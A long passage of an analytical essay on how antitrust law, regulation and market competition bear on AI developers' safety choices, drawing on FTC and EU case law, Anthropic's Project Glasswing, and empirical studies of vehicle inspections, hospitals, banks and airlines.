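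The same section forbids unfair acts, and here B might be liable even if it said nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against a hotel group with poor computer security. Hackers had stolen payment details from more than 619,000 customers. Skipping safety tests on an AI model could be unfair on similar grounds, though the FTC would have to connect the missing tests to a likely injury. It might also have to persuade a court that households harmed by someone else's use of the model count as consumers.

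In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot makers to provide information about how their products affect children and how the companies test them, according to Platformer's *Are Republicans changing their minds about AI safety?* A year later it confirmed a broader investigation into possible deception and consumer harm, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan doubted the investigation would be serious, because Ferguson has said the President decides what the agency does.

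Even a successful case would do little to B's market lead, because the FTC's remedies would not give A the hospitals it lost. The FTC can order B to stop, and can seek penalties if B later breaks the order. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual route to court to recover money for consumers. Its other ways of recovering money are mostly slower or narrower.

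Section 5 also bans "unfair methods of competition", a phrase that covers everything the Sherman Act prohibits and some conduct beyond it. In 2022, under Khan, the FTC issued a policy statement interpreting this extra power broadly. A future commission might argue that a developer competes unfairly when it saves money by endangering the public. Courts have been reluctant to go that far. In a 1984 case about the makers of a petrol additive, an appeals court required evidence either of anticompetitive intent or that the companies had no independent business reason for their conduct. B has an obvious business reason to release early.

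The FTC probably cannot solve this by writing a general rule for AI developers. It tried to ban most agreements that stop workers from joining competitors, but in 2024 a Texas federal court blocked the ban nationwide and held that the FTC has no express power to make substantive rules about unfair methods of competition. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the FTC gave up defending the ban in September 2025. In 1973 an appeals court had read the agency's rule-making power more broadly, so the question could return. For now the FTC must bring cases one at a time, and only it can bring them, because section 5 gives competitors no right to sue.

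### Developers A and B under these rules

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to the two developers. No court has decided any of these cases for an AI developer. The European column covers only Article 102.

| Conduct | US antitrust law | EU Article 102 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins hospitals through careful testing | Lawful | Lawful, even if A becomes dominant |
| A is dominant and supplies its model only with its own monitoring software, saying that other software is unsafe | Unlawful if it shuts out rivals and A cannot show a better product | Probably an abuse, as in *Hilti* |
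| A is dominant and refuses to connect B's tool to its platform | Usually lawful under *Trinko* | Lawful if the connection would endanger the platform |
| B skips tests, makes no false claims and takes an early lead | Lawful | Outside Article 102 until B is dominant |
| B wins a monopoly by lying about its tests | Possibly unlawful, on the theory in *Klein* | Covers only lies that B tells once it is dominant |
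| B is dominant and breaks a safety law | The breach alone is not enough | The breach can help to prove an abuse |

An authority can apply most of these rules without deciding how safe a model is. If A requires hospitals to buy its monitoring software, a court can look at what happened to rival suppliers. The court needs to assess safety only if A claims the requirement made its product better, and A then has to produce the evidence. This is the strongest practical argument for the ordinary rules, because competition authorities employ lawyers and economists and have little experience of testing AI models.

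The ordinary rules are also slow to enforce. In *Too little, too late*, Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argue mainly that after-the-fact antitrust enforcement can't keep pace with technology markets. Enel X asked for access to Android Auto in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. Seven years would cover several generations of AI models. A competitor that A shut out unlawfully might go bankrupt before it won its case, and its customers would have learned to work with A's model in the meantime.

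Faster courts could reduce delays in enforcement, but they would not help against B, because the American rules themselves have a gap. Suppose B skips its ten weeks of tests, says nothing about them, releases first and signs up most hospitals on ordinary contracts. The hospitals stay for the next three years, and B acquires monopoly power. A plaintiff would then have to identify the conduct that excluded A. Releasing early is competition, as it was for Uber, and B told no lie that could support a claim like Klein's. The danger to households would not count against B, for the same reason that protecting them would not count in A's favour. B's lead may therefore be lawful under US antitrust law even though it came from skipping the tests.

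Some supporters of the ordinary rules see this as the proper result, since a court that punished B would in effect be using competition law to enforce safety standards. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts wanted regulation before release because, the expert argued, the major developers have shown that they lack the right incentives. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) also warned that without enforceable standards some companies would cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences.

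The gap is narrower outside federal antitrust law. California's unfair competition law lets a business that has lost money sue over a competitor's unlawful practices, but only for an injunction or restitution. German law lets a competitor claim damages, without proving dominance, for the breach of a rule meant to regulate market conduct if the breach noticeably affects other market participants. Both laws depend on B having broken a legal rule. If the ten weeks of tests were only accepted practice and not a legal requirement, B could keep its hospitals under these laws too.

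## The case that safety is used to keep rivals out

A legislature could close that gap by making the ten weeks of tests a legal requirement. Developer A would probably support the law, which would not add to its costs because it already runs the tests. Sceptics distrust that support because the law would delay A's competitors by ten weeks, which would help A whether or not the tests protect anyone. A leader can gain similarly when it cites safety as its reason for withholding a model, or when it helps write the standards that its competitors' models must meet.

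### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a firm might prefer a burdensome rule to a price war. A firm that sells below cost to drive out a competitor loses money first and may not recover it later. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, it gains at once, because the competitor has to sell less or charge more even if it stays in business. The firm doesn't need more money than its competitor to do this, and the damage can be hard to undo. They point out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the leader almost nothing.

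Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm gains from a measure that raises costs if

ΔMC/ΔAC > 1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ)

where:

- ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit;
- ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost;
- σ is the dominant firm's market share;
- ε is the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent;
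- εₛ is the percentage by which the small firms' output grows when the price rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose A has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The right-hand side is then 2, so A gains from a rule that adds more than two dollars to its rivals' costs for every dollar it adds to its own. If A has 80 per cent of the market, the figure rises to 3.5, because such small rivals have little effect on the price. If A already does what the rule requires, its own costs don't rise, so it gains from any cost the rule adds to its rivals.

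Many safety duties do not fit this formula, since an annual audit may cost the same however many customers a developer serves. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concerned variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost mainly affects whether a small developer can afford to be in the market. Take a duty that costs every developer $50 million a year:

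| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue that the duty takes |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 1% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $200 million | 25% |

If the smallest of these developers made a profit of 20 per cent of revenue before the rule, the $50 million annual cost turns its $40 million profit into a $10 million loss, and it will close unless it expects to grow quickly. The largest can recover the same cost by raising prices 0.1 per cent, if it loses no sales. A newcomer that spends two years building its first model under the rule must find an extra $100 million before it sells anything.

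Not every costly standard is bad. Salop and Scheffman hold that a measure that raises costs and prices leaves society worse off if it doesn't make buyers value the product more. If it does, an analyst has to weigh that gain against the higher price. Hospitals, for example, might be willing to pay more if every AI model on offer met a proper standard. Salop and Scheffman's economic model also counts only firms and buyers, so any protection for households would be a further benefit.

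### Who gains from safety regulation

*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an October 2026 opinion article in The American Conservative, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a legislature or agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Amodei had called for regulation of the frontier developers, permanent outside evaluators inside them, and a narrow antitrust waiver. The article argues that only rich, established companies could bear the burden, and it raises the possibility that open models, which Amodei did not mention, are the real target. According to PYMNTS, lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

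A law requiring every developer to watch for misuse and cut off abusers could shut out open models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could comply by monitoring them, but the maker of a model that anyone can download could not, because it has no control over the copies. Such a law might remove the cheap followers that, according to Goldstein and Salib, keep the leaders' profits short-lived. But the lack of control is also dangerous, since nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to help intruders attack a water company.

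The article likens the developers to the "bootleggers and Baptists" who supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers did so because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. A single developer can have both motives. If a rival's safety shortcuts let it undercut a more careful developer, a law against those shortcuts makes models safer and also protects the careful developer's margin. Its managers may not know which matters more to them. The article infers Amodei's motive from who would profit and offers no direct evidence of what he wants. The same reasoning would cast suspicion on any careful company that asks others to be careful.

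Antitrust law does little to prevent regulatory capture. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws against their competitors, the truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid attempts to influence legislation, even when the purpose is to hurt a rival. A could therefore lobby openly for the ten-week rule.

Developers have less protection from antitrust law when they write standards privately. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from AI Central, argues that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a class of models also influences when a competitor's model may reach the market. Similarly, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with their own recruits, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The steel makers said plastic gave off toxic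 fumes in a fire. That concern may have been genuine, but companies that stood to gain from keeping plastic out had decided the vote. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat their conduct as protected lobbying.

A legislature can protect small developers from heavy compliance costs by exempting them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that Anthropic publicly supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under a similar rule, the $200 million developer in the table would avoid the $50 million cost. A developer whose revenue rose just above $500 million would suddenly have to spend about 10 per cent of it on compliance, which might persuade it to stay small or sell itself to a leader. An exemption also leaves a gap in protection, because a small company's model can be as useful to an intruder as a large one's.

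Exempting small firms from a rule does not prove that the large firms mean well, because the large firms can still use the rule to avoid competing with one another. The American Conservative reports that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations during the Depression that would keep prices high, and that his plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees.

### Project Glasswing

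Anthropic imposed the best-known safety restriction of 2026, though no law required it. On 7 April it announced that a group of technology and security companies would have access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model, which it had not released to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks and made large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. The companies would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar one.

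Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

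Madhavi Singh raised the antitrust objection in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. She argued that Google could use Anthropic's Mythos model to secure its browser, while its smaller competitors could not use it to secure their products. Those competitors would be easier to attack once the model went on general sale. CrowdStrike would gain a similar advantage over smaller security firms. She found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies maintained critical infrastructure, since Meta and Oracle were left out. She also recalled that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm it feared did not follow.

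The GPT-2 comparison looks weaker now. By October, Glasswing partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). More than 33,000 were critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners and that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. All these figures come from Anthropic. If they are roughly right, an attacker with the same model could have done great damage. But they also support Singh's argument, because any weakness a partner fixed in those months may have remained in the software of a competitor without access.

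Anthropic first widened access on 2 June, when *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. A successful attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing partners by the scale of potential harm is a sensible way to reduce harm quickly, but it also favours large firms. A browser with two million users would fail such a test however vulnerable it was, while its largest competitor would pass. A company trying to please its biggest customers would have drawn up a similar list to one choosing partners for security reasons.

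In October Anthropic replaced invitation with application. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies continued limits on the ground that the skills that let a security team find and fix a weakness also help an attacker exploit it. The programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
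| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized | A few organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids |

Small security firms, whose exclusion Singh had criticised, can now apply for the first tier. Help Net Security reports that existing Glasswing members move into the top tier without new approval for the models they already use, so they keep some of their early advantage. Two days after the change, Anthropic (2026) began offering regular free scans to open-source projects, so maintainers can learn about weaknesses in their projects without direct access to the model.

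By mid-November, vetted organisations could buy the newest version, Mythos 5.2, for $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for the April preview. The public could use the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that limit its use in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also reports that Claude Security, the company's own product for scanning software, runs on Mythos 5.2. A security firm that fails the vetting therefore competes against a product built on a version it cannot buy. This gives Anthropic a commercial interest in who passes, which was much less obvious in April.

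### Refusing to sell and agreeing to exclude

Singh bases her objection on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements. She regards Glasswing as clearly joint action and warns that a court might condemn it as a collective refusal to deal without examining its effects. Whether she is right depends on who decided to exclude the others.

If Anthropic alone chose the members, it was choosing its customers, which even a monopolist is largely free to do under *Trinko*. Anthropic has a contract with each partner, but agreeing to supply one company does not necessarily mean agreeing to exclude another. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the automatic ban on boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. Courts judge other supply arrangements by their effects.

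The position would be different if partners had helped keep their competitors out. Salop and Scheffman cite Klor's, a shop whose larger competitor, Broadway-Hale, may have induced many suppliers to stop dealing with it. If two competing security companies in Glasswing had jointly insisted that Anthropic turn away smaller firms, a court could treat that as a boycott, even if the two companies sincerely thought the smaller firms were careless. Singh reports no such request.

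The partners shared information and best practices with one another, and some of them compete. Telling a competitor about a weakness in code that both companies use should cause little legal difficulty, but discussing prices or release dates would cause a great deal. Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a plan. A letter doesn't rule out a later case, but it makes one much less likely. The department could insist on limits to what the partners share and how long their exclusive access lasts, and could check that their practices don't become standards that newcomers must meet. It issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

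In Europe, Anthropic's refusal to supply a particular company would fall under Article 102 only if Anthropic were dominant. Anthropic could then argue, as *Android Auto* allows, that giving the company access would create a real security risk. That argument is easier to make about an unvetted company than about a security firm with good controls that stands out only because it competes with Claude Security.

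### One careful company as a single point of failure

Relying on one developer may be dangerous even if it has never misused a safety rule and its models really are the safest. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a single model for certain medical diagnoses whose flaw leads it to give plausible but wrong answers. Doctors everywhere would make the same mistakes, and hospitals would have few alternatives to switch to.

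In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals could be supplied in two ways. Developer A could supply them all, with a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault in any year, or four less careful developers could supply 250 each, with each developer having a 2 per cent chance.

| | A alone | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that at least some are affected | 1% | 7.8% |
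| Chance that all are affected in the same year | 1% | About 1 in 6 million |

Choosing A, the more careful developer, halves the average harm but makes a complete failure far more likely. If patients can go to another hospital when one has to stop work, the four developers may be the better choice despite their worse record. The last figure assumes that faults are independent, but developers that train on similar data with similar methods may well make similar mistakes. Using four developers also doesn't protect against an intruder, who needs only one badly guarded model and has more to choose from.

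Users of Anthropic's models have already experienced this problem. The US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. A defender that had built its work around Mythos lost access because of someone else's decision, which did not require a fault in the model.

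Narechania and Sitaraman also object to the power a leading company gains outside its market. Large companies influence which laws politicians consider, often on subjects far from their own business, and a few model providers could influence what information people see. Glasswing gave Anthropic a different kind of power. For two months, the company largely decided whose software most deserved early protection, a choice people might expect a public authority to make. The government's role in the top tier now provides some check on that power, although the suspension of Mythos 5 shows that government control has its own risks.

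### Treating AI developers as utilities

Narechania and Sitaraman would reduce this power mainly through rules made in advance, using the law of railroads, telephone networks and other utilities. They expect ordinary antitrust cases to be slow and difficult to win. They argue for acting early because regulators say they know too little while a technology is new, and by the time they know enough, the companies are too powerful to regulate easily.

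Separation is one of their main remedies. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own shipments. A similar rule would bar companies that rent out cloud computing from developing models. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on favouritism, because a regulator would only have to check which businesses a company is in. It would affect Google, which does both, much more than Anthropic, which rents its computing power from others. To address the conflict over Claude Security, a regulator would have to extend the rule to separate models from the products built on them.

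They also propose equal access, under which a company must serve every customer on the same published terms, sometimes at prices set by a regulator. They would consider applying this to foundation models as well as to chips and cloud services. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, likewise wants AI policy to be based on non-discrimination and interoperability, meaning that competing systems can work together. A strict duty to serve everyone would have made Glasswing impossible. A regulator could reconcile equal access with security by letting Anthropic keep its security test but requiring it to publish the test and apply it equally to all applicants.

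Price regulation is harder to reconcile with safety. Narechania and Sitaraman say regulators should allow a reasonable return on invested capital. That return could cover A's spending on testing, but it might not include the premium that keeps A careful in Shapiro's model.

Governments could also provide computing power themselves or support cooperatives, which belong to their users. A public service would help if a private provider failed, but only if it owned its equipment, because a service that rented from Amazon or Google would fail along with them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public developer would do well, since private money is already plentiful and skilled engineers are scarce. They also think the programme contradicts itself, because utility regulation manages a monopoly while the other remedies try to create competitors. The contradiction is smaller if regulators use different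 tools for cloud computing and for models.

Narechania and Sitaraman concede in a footnote that regulation may create barriers to entry. A licence with a fixed cost of $50 million a year would burden small developers just as much if an antimonopoly regulator had designed it.

### Evidence of the real motive

A competition authority can often act without knowing why a company did something. AI Central points out that American courts examine whether cooperation between competitors stays tied to its legitimate aim and how it affects competition, neither of which requires proof of insincerity. Motive matters more to legislators, who depend on leading developers for much of their information about AI's dangers and need to know how far to trust it.

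The details of the rule a developer supports reveal more about its motives than its support for rules in general. If the developer is concerned about safety, it should accept a version that gives the same protection with less burden on newcomers, such as free public testing facilities or duties that depend on what a model can do. If it opposes every such version, or wants the law to require a particular test that only it is equipped to run, it probably wants the burden on newcomers. Internal documents could also help show its motive. A forecast of fewer successful attacks would suggest a concern for safety, while a forecast of how many competitors will leave the market would suggest an intent to exclude them.

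For a restriction like Glasswing, the best evidence would be the applications that Anthropic refused. Suppose it approved 90 per cent of well-protected applicants that don't compete with it or its partners, but only 40 per cent of equally well-protected applicants that do. Security could hardly explain the difference. To test for such a gap, an authority would have to compare refused and approved applications from firms with similar controls.

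The timing of wider access is harder to interpret. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. Once anyone can get such a model elsewhere, withholding Mythos will protect very little, and Anthropic will also have a commercial reason to sell it more widely. Widening access is therefore stronger evidence of good faith if it happens before competitors catch up, which makes the June expansion better evidence than the October one. On Anthropic's own page, Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7 per cent on simulated cyber operations and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61 per cent. The two companies used different tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that Anthropic had a serious competitor by November, and perhaps earlier.

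## Whether competition makes developers less careful

In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court assumed that competition makes products safer. In the race models, competition makes AI less safe. Neither view is based on measurements of what firms do when they gain a rival. Economists have made such measurements in other industries, with mixed results. New rivals made vehicle inspectors more lenient in New York and Chile. Competition between English hospitals seems to have done slight harm in the 1990s but saved lives after 2006.

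Competition's effect on how careful developers are depends largely on whether customers can see how safe a product is, whether they want it to be safe, and who is harmed when it isn't.

### Vehicle inspections

Private garages in New York State test whether cars' emissions controls work. Drivers choose the garage and must pay for repairs if their car fails, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice. Garages want to keep drivers as repair customers, and drivers are 11 per cent less likely to return the next year to a garage that failed them. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can be lenient.

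Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 garages and other testing stations carried out from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same area. Each extra competitor raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, this increase amounts to a little over 1 per cent of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

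Stations with more neighbours might be better at repairs, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Stations that tested only their owners' fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours. Among stations open to the public, newcomers responded to each nearby competitor about four times as strongly as established stations did.

The most useful comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but the car then needs many miles of driving to complete its self-checks. The rules let cars from 2000 or earlier take the test with two checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, which makes cheating harder on newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones, so the stricter rule removed almost all of the effect of competition without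 reducing the number of competitors.

Chile provides stronger evidence, because its government decides through public tenders how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area. The working paper *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) could therefore follow the same firms and cars before and after a new competitor arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. A new competitor raised the overall pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. It raised the pass rate for emissions by about 5 points, from 90 per cent, so the firms rejected about half as many polluting cars.

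The change was largest in areas that previously had only one firm, and further competitors added little. This may explain why the New York effect is so small. Nearly half of the stations there had no competitor within 0.2 miles, but a driver could easily go a little further. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found virtually no effect. For AI, this suggests that going from one frontier developer to two could matter much more than going from four to five. In Gan's model of racing labs, most of the added danger also comes from the first few rivals.

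The Chilean inspections cover both emissions and mechanical safety, and pass rates for the two rose by about the same amount. Monitoring stations in areas with a new competitor recorded about 20 per cent more air pollution, but the economists found no effect on traffic accidents. They suggest that drivers learn of a mechanical fault even when the inspector passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have more reason to respond to bad brakes, which put them at risk in a crash, than to a dirty engine, whose exhaust affects other people. Accidents also have many other causes, so a small effect could be hard to detect. Even so, this is a rare case in which the same laxity applied to risks for buyers and risks for outsiders, and the measurable harm fell only on outsiders.

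Barahona and colleagues conclude that each area should have a single inspection firm. They calculate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31 per cent higher than they would be with one. Customers would lose little, because competition has not improved cleanliness, signs or access at inspection sites. It has cut inspection times by 26 per cent, though some of that may reflect less thorough work. Supporters of longer leads could cite this finding as proof that monopoly can protect the public, but this monopoly is very different from the one Developer A might acquire, because the government chooses the firm by tender, the tender sets the price, and the firm can lose its concession for misconduct.

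The closest parallel in AI may be the outside evaluators that test developers' models. An evaluator that depends on developers for its next contract has the same reason to be lenient as a garage that depends on the drivers whose cars it inspects. Barahona and colleagues suggest that where it is politically impossible to have a single firm do all the inspections, the government could assign each driver to a station. A regulator could likewise assign evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose. Developers' customers can also want leniency. Someone who finds a model's refusals annoying may move to one that refuses less, and so may someone who wants help breaking into computer systems.

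### Hospitals under two sets of rules

Patients want safe hospitals, so competition should help them if they can tell which hospitals are safe. England's National Health Service (NHS) tried competition twice, under different rules.

From 1991, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and from family doctors who held budgets for their patients. These buyers negotiated over price but had very little information about quality. The government published no death rates for individual hospitals until 1999. Propper, Burgess and Green (2004), in *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, used death rates after heart attacks from 1995 to 1998, averaged for each hospital to reduce the effect of chance. They measured competition by how many hospitals patients could reach, whether or not patients used them.

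In an earlier version of the work, Propper, Burgess and Green (2000) found slightly higher death rates where competition was stronger, after adjusting for the kinds of patients in each area and the size and type of hospital. They think competition pushed hospitals to save money because buyers could compare prices much more easily than quality. But they compared different hospitals over a single period, and cities have both more hospitals and sicker people. If their adjustments missed some of that sickness, the deaths it caused would look like an effect of competition.

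The second attempt came in 2006, when patients who needed hospital treatment were given a choice of at least five hospitals, with information on waiting times and, from 2007, on quality. The government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals before and after the change. Death rates after heart attacks had been higher in areas with many competing hospitals than in other areas, but after the change they were lower.

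Their main estimate is that a 10 per cent increase in market concentration raised the death rate after heart attacks by 2.46 per cent. For a hospital at the average rate of 13.2 per cent, that means about one more death for every 300 patients. Hospitals facing more competition achieved better results without spending more. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), which summarises the published version, survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. *Does hospital competition save lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) studied the same reform and, according to Gaynor and colleagues, also found fewer heart-attack deaths in the more competitive areas.

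Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital. The economists use their deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run, on the theory that a hospital trying to attract patients for planned operations will improve its other care too. The reform changed prices, choice and information at about the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most. Most American studies of hospitals with fixed prices also find that competition saves lives, but one study of Los Angeles found more deaths where there was more competition.

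### Why the effect changes direction

A formula that Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published in 1954 helps to explain the two English results. They were writing about advertising and product quality, but the reasoning carries over to safety for buyers. A firm that sets its own price earns the most when

safety spending ÷ revenue = eₛ ÷ eₚ

where:

- eₛ is the percentage by which the firm's sales grow when it spends 1 per cent more on safety;
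- eₚ is the percentage by which its sales fall when it raises its price by 1 per cent.

More rivals usually make eₚ larger, because customers can switch when a firm raises its price. This reduces the firm's margin, so each customer it wins through safety is worth less. Safety spending keeps its share of revenue only if eₛ grows just as fast. The table uses invented figures.

| Market | eₚ | eₛ | Share of revenue spent on safety |
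|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Many rivals, and buyers can compare safety | 5 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Many rivals, and buyers cannot compare safety | 5 | 0.2 | 4% |

The hospitals of the 1990s fit the last row. The government removed the downward pressure on margins when it fixed prices in 2006, and it made patients more sensitive to quality by publishing information. In New York and Chile, drivers valued leniency, so firms that spent more on strictness lost customers and eₛ was negative. Competition made these firms less careful because it made them more responsive to their customers.

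Today's AI market resembles the hospital market of the 1990s more than that of 2006. Developers set their own prices, and a hospital choosing between A and B can compare prices and benchmark scores in an afternoon but can't easily find out that B skipped ten weeks of tests. If it could, more competition might well push B to run them. Better information for buyers would do much less for the households whose water supply an intruder might cut off, because eₛ for their safety stays close to zero however many developers there are.

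### Banks and airlines

Bank depositors also have little reason to choose a careful bank, because deposit insurance repays most of them if their bank fails. Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, studied large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when new laws were exposing them to more competition. He measured a bank's market power by how far its market value exceeded the book value of its assets. Banks with more market power held more capital as a cushion against losses. They also paid less interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, which suggests that the holders of those deposits thought these banks were safer.

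Keeley's explanation was that a bank protected from competition has a valuable licence, which it would lose if it failed. Competition makes the licence less valuable, so the bank has less reason to avoid a gamble. This is close to Klein and Leffler's argument about a seller with something to lose. But a bank is punished by its own insolvency, which is more certain than the punishment an AI developer would face if its model harmed outsiders.

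John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that Keeley's side had overlooked the borrowers. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans. Businesses that pay more interest need a bigger success to make a profit, so they take larger risks and default more often. On this account, competition can make banks safer by lowering interest rates. The argument is theoretical, but it applies to any supplier whose customers also affect safety. If Developer A charged hospitals a very high price for its model, the hospitals might have less money to check the model's advice.

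*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. This is consistent with airlines cutting maintenance when money is short. But an airline can lose money without facing more rivals, for example when fuel becomes expensive, and poor management could cause both losses and accidents. Airlines also work under detailed safety rules and cannot hide a crash, whereas nobody may ever trace an attack on a water company to a carelessly tested AI model.

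### Firms that build on another company's model

Many people use AI through products that one company builds on another company's model, and both companies can spend money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one provider and several competing firms. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice would damage the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to train the chatbot further or pay the provider for a safer model.

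The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, the firms add their own safety training, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost of serving a customer is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where:

- a is the cost of serving a customer with a perfectly trained model;
- b is the extra cost of safety failures when training is minimal;
- k is the amount of safety data that the firm adds;
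- n is the amount that the provider supplies, counting the model's basic level of safety as 1;
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carry over to the firm's particular use;
- β measures how quickly more data reduce failures.

Each firm keeps adding data until the next piece costs more than it brings in. Tsoy finds that competing firms add more data than they would if they were maximising their joint profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which lets it serve more people, including some it takes from other firms. The firm gains from the customers it takes, but they aren't new to the industry as a whole.

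More competitors do not necessarily bring more safety. In Tsoy's formulas, extra firms divide the market into smaller shares, and a firm with fewer customers gains less from preventing failures. The table shows the formulas' results when firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical and β is 1. It sets the safety level that two competing firms choose at 100, and assumes that firms still add some data of their own.

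| Number of firms | Level of safety training each firm chooses | Level that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Both columns fall as firms enter, but the second falls faster. Competition therefore raises safety spending relative to what the firms would choose together, but each firm spends less than it would with fewer rivals. Quoting only the first result would make competition look much better than it does in the model. With many firms the total can rise again, because the provider's training improves every firm's product at once and the provider can charge more firms for it.

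The provider may still do too little training, because it pays for the training before it bargains and the firms then keep part of the benefit. Suppose each firm pays a flat subscription, the provider captures half of the benefit, and ρ is one half. The formulas then imply that the provider does about a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit. The firms would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but no single firm has enough reason to pay for training that also helps its competitors. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so this result comes from bargaining and does not show whether a second provider would make the first more or less careful.

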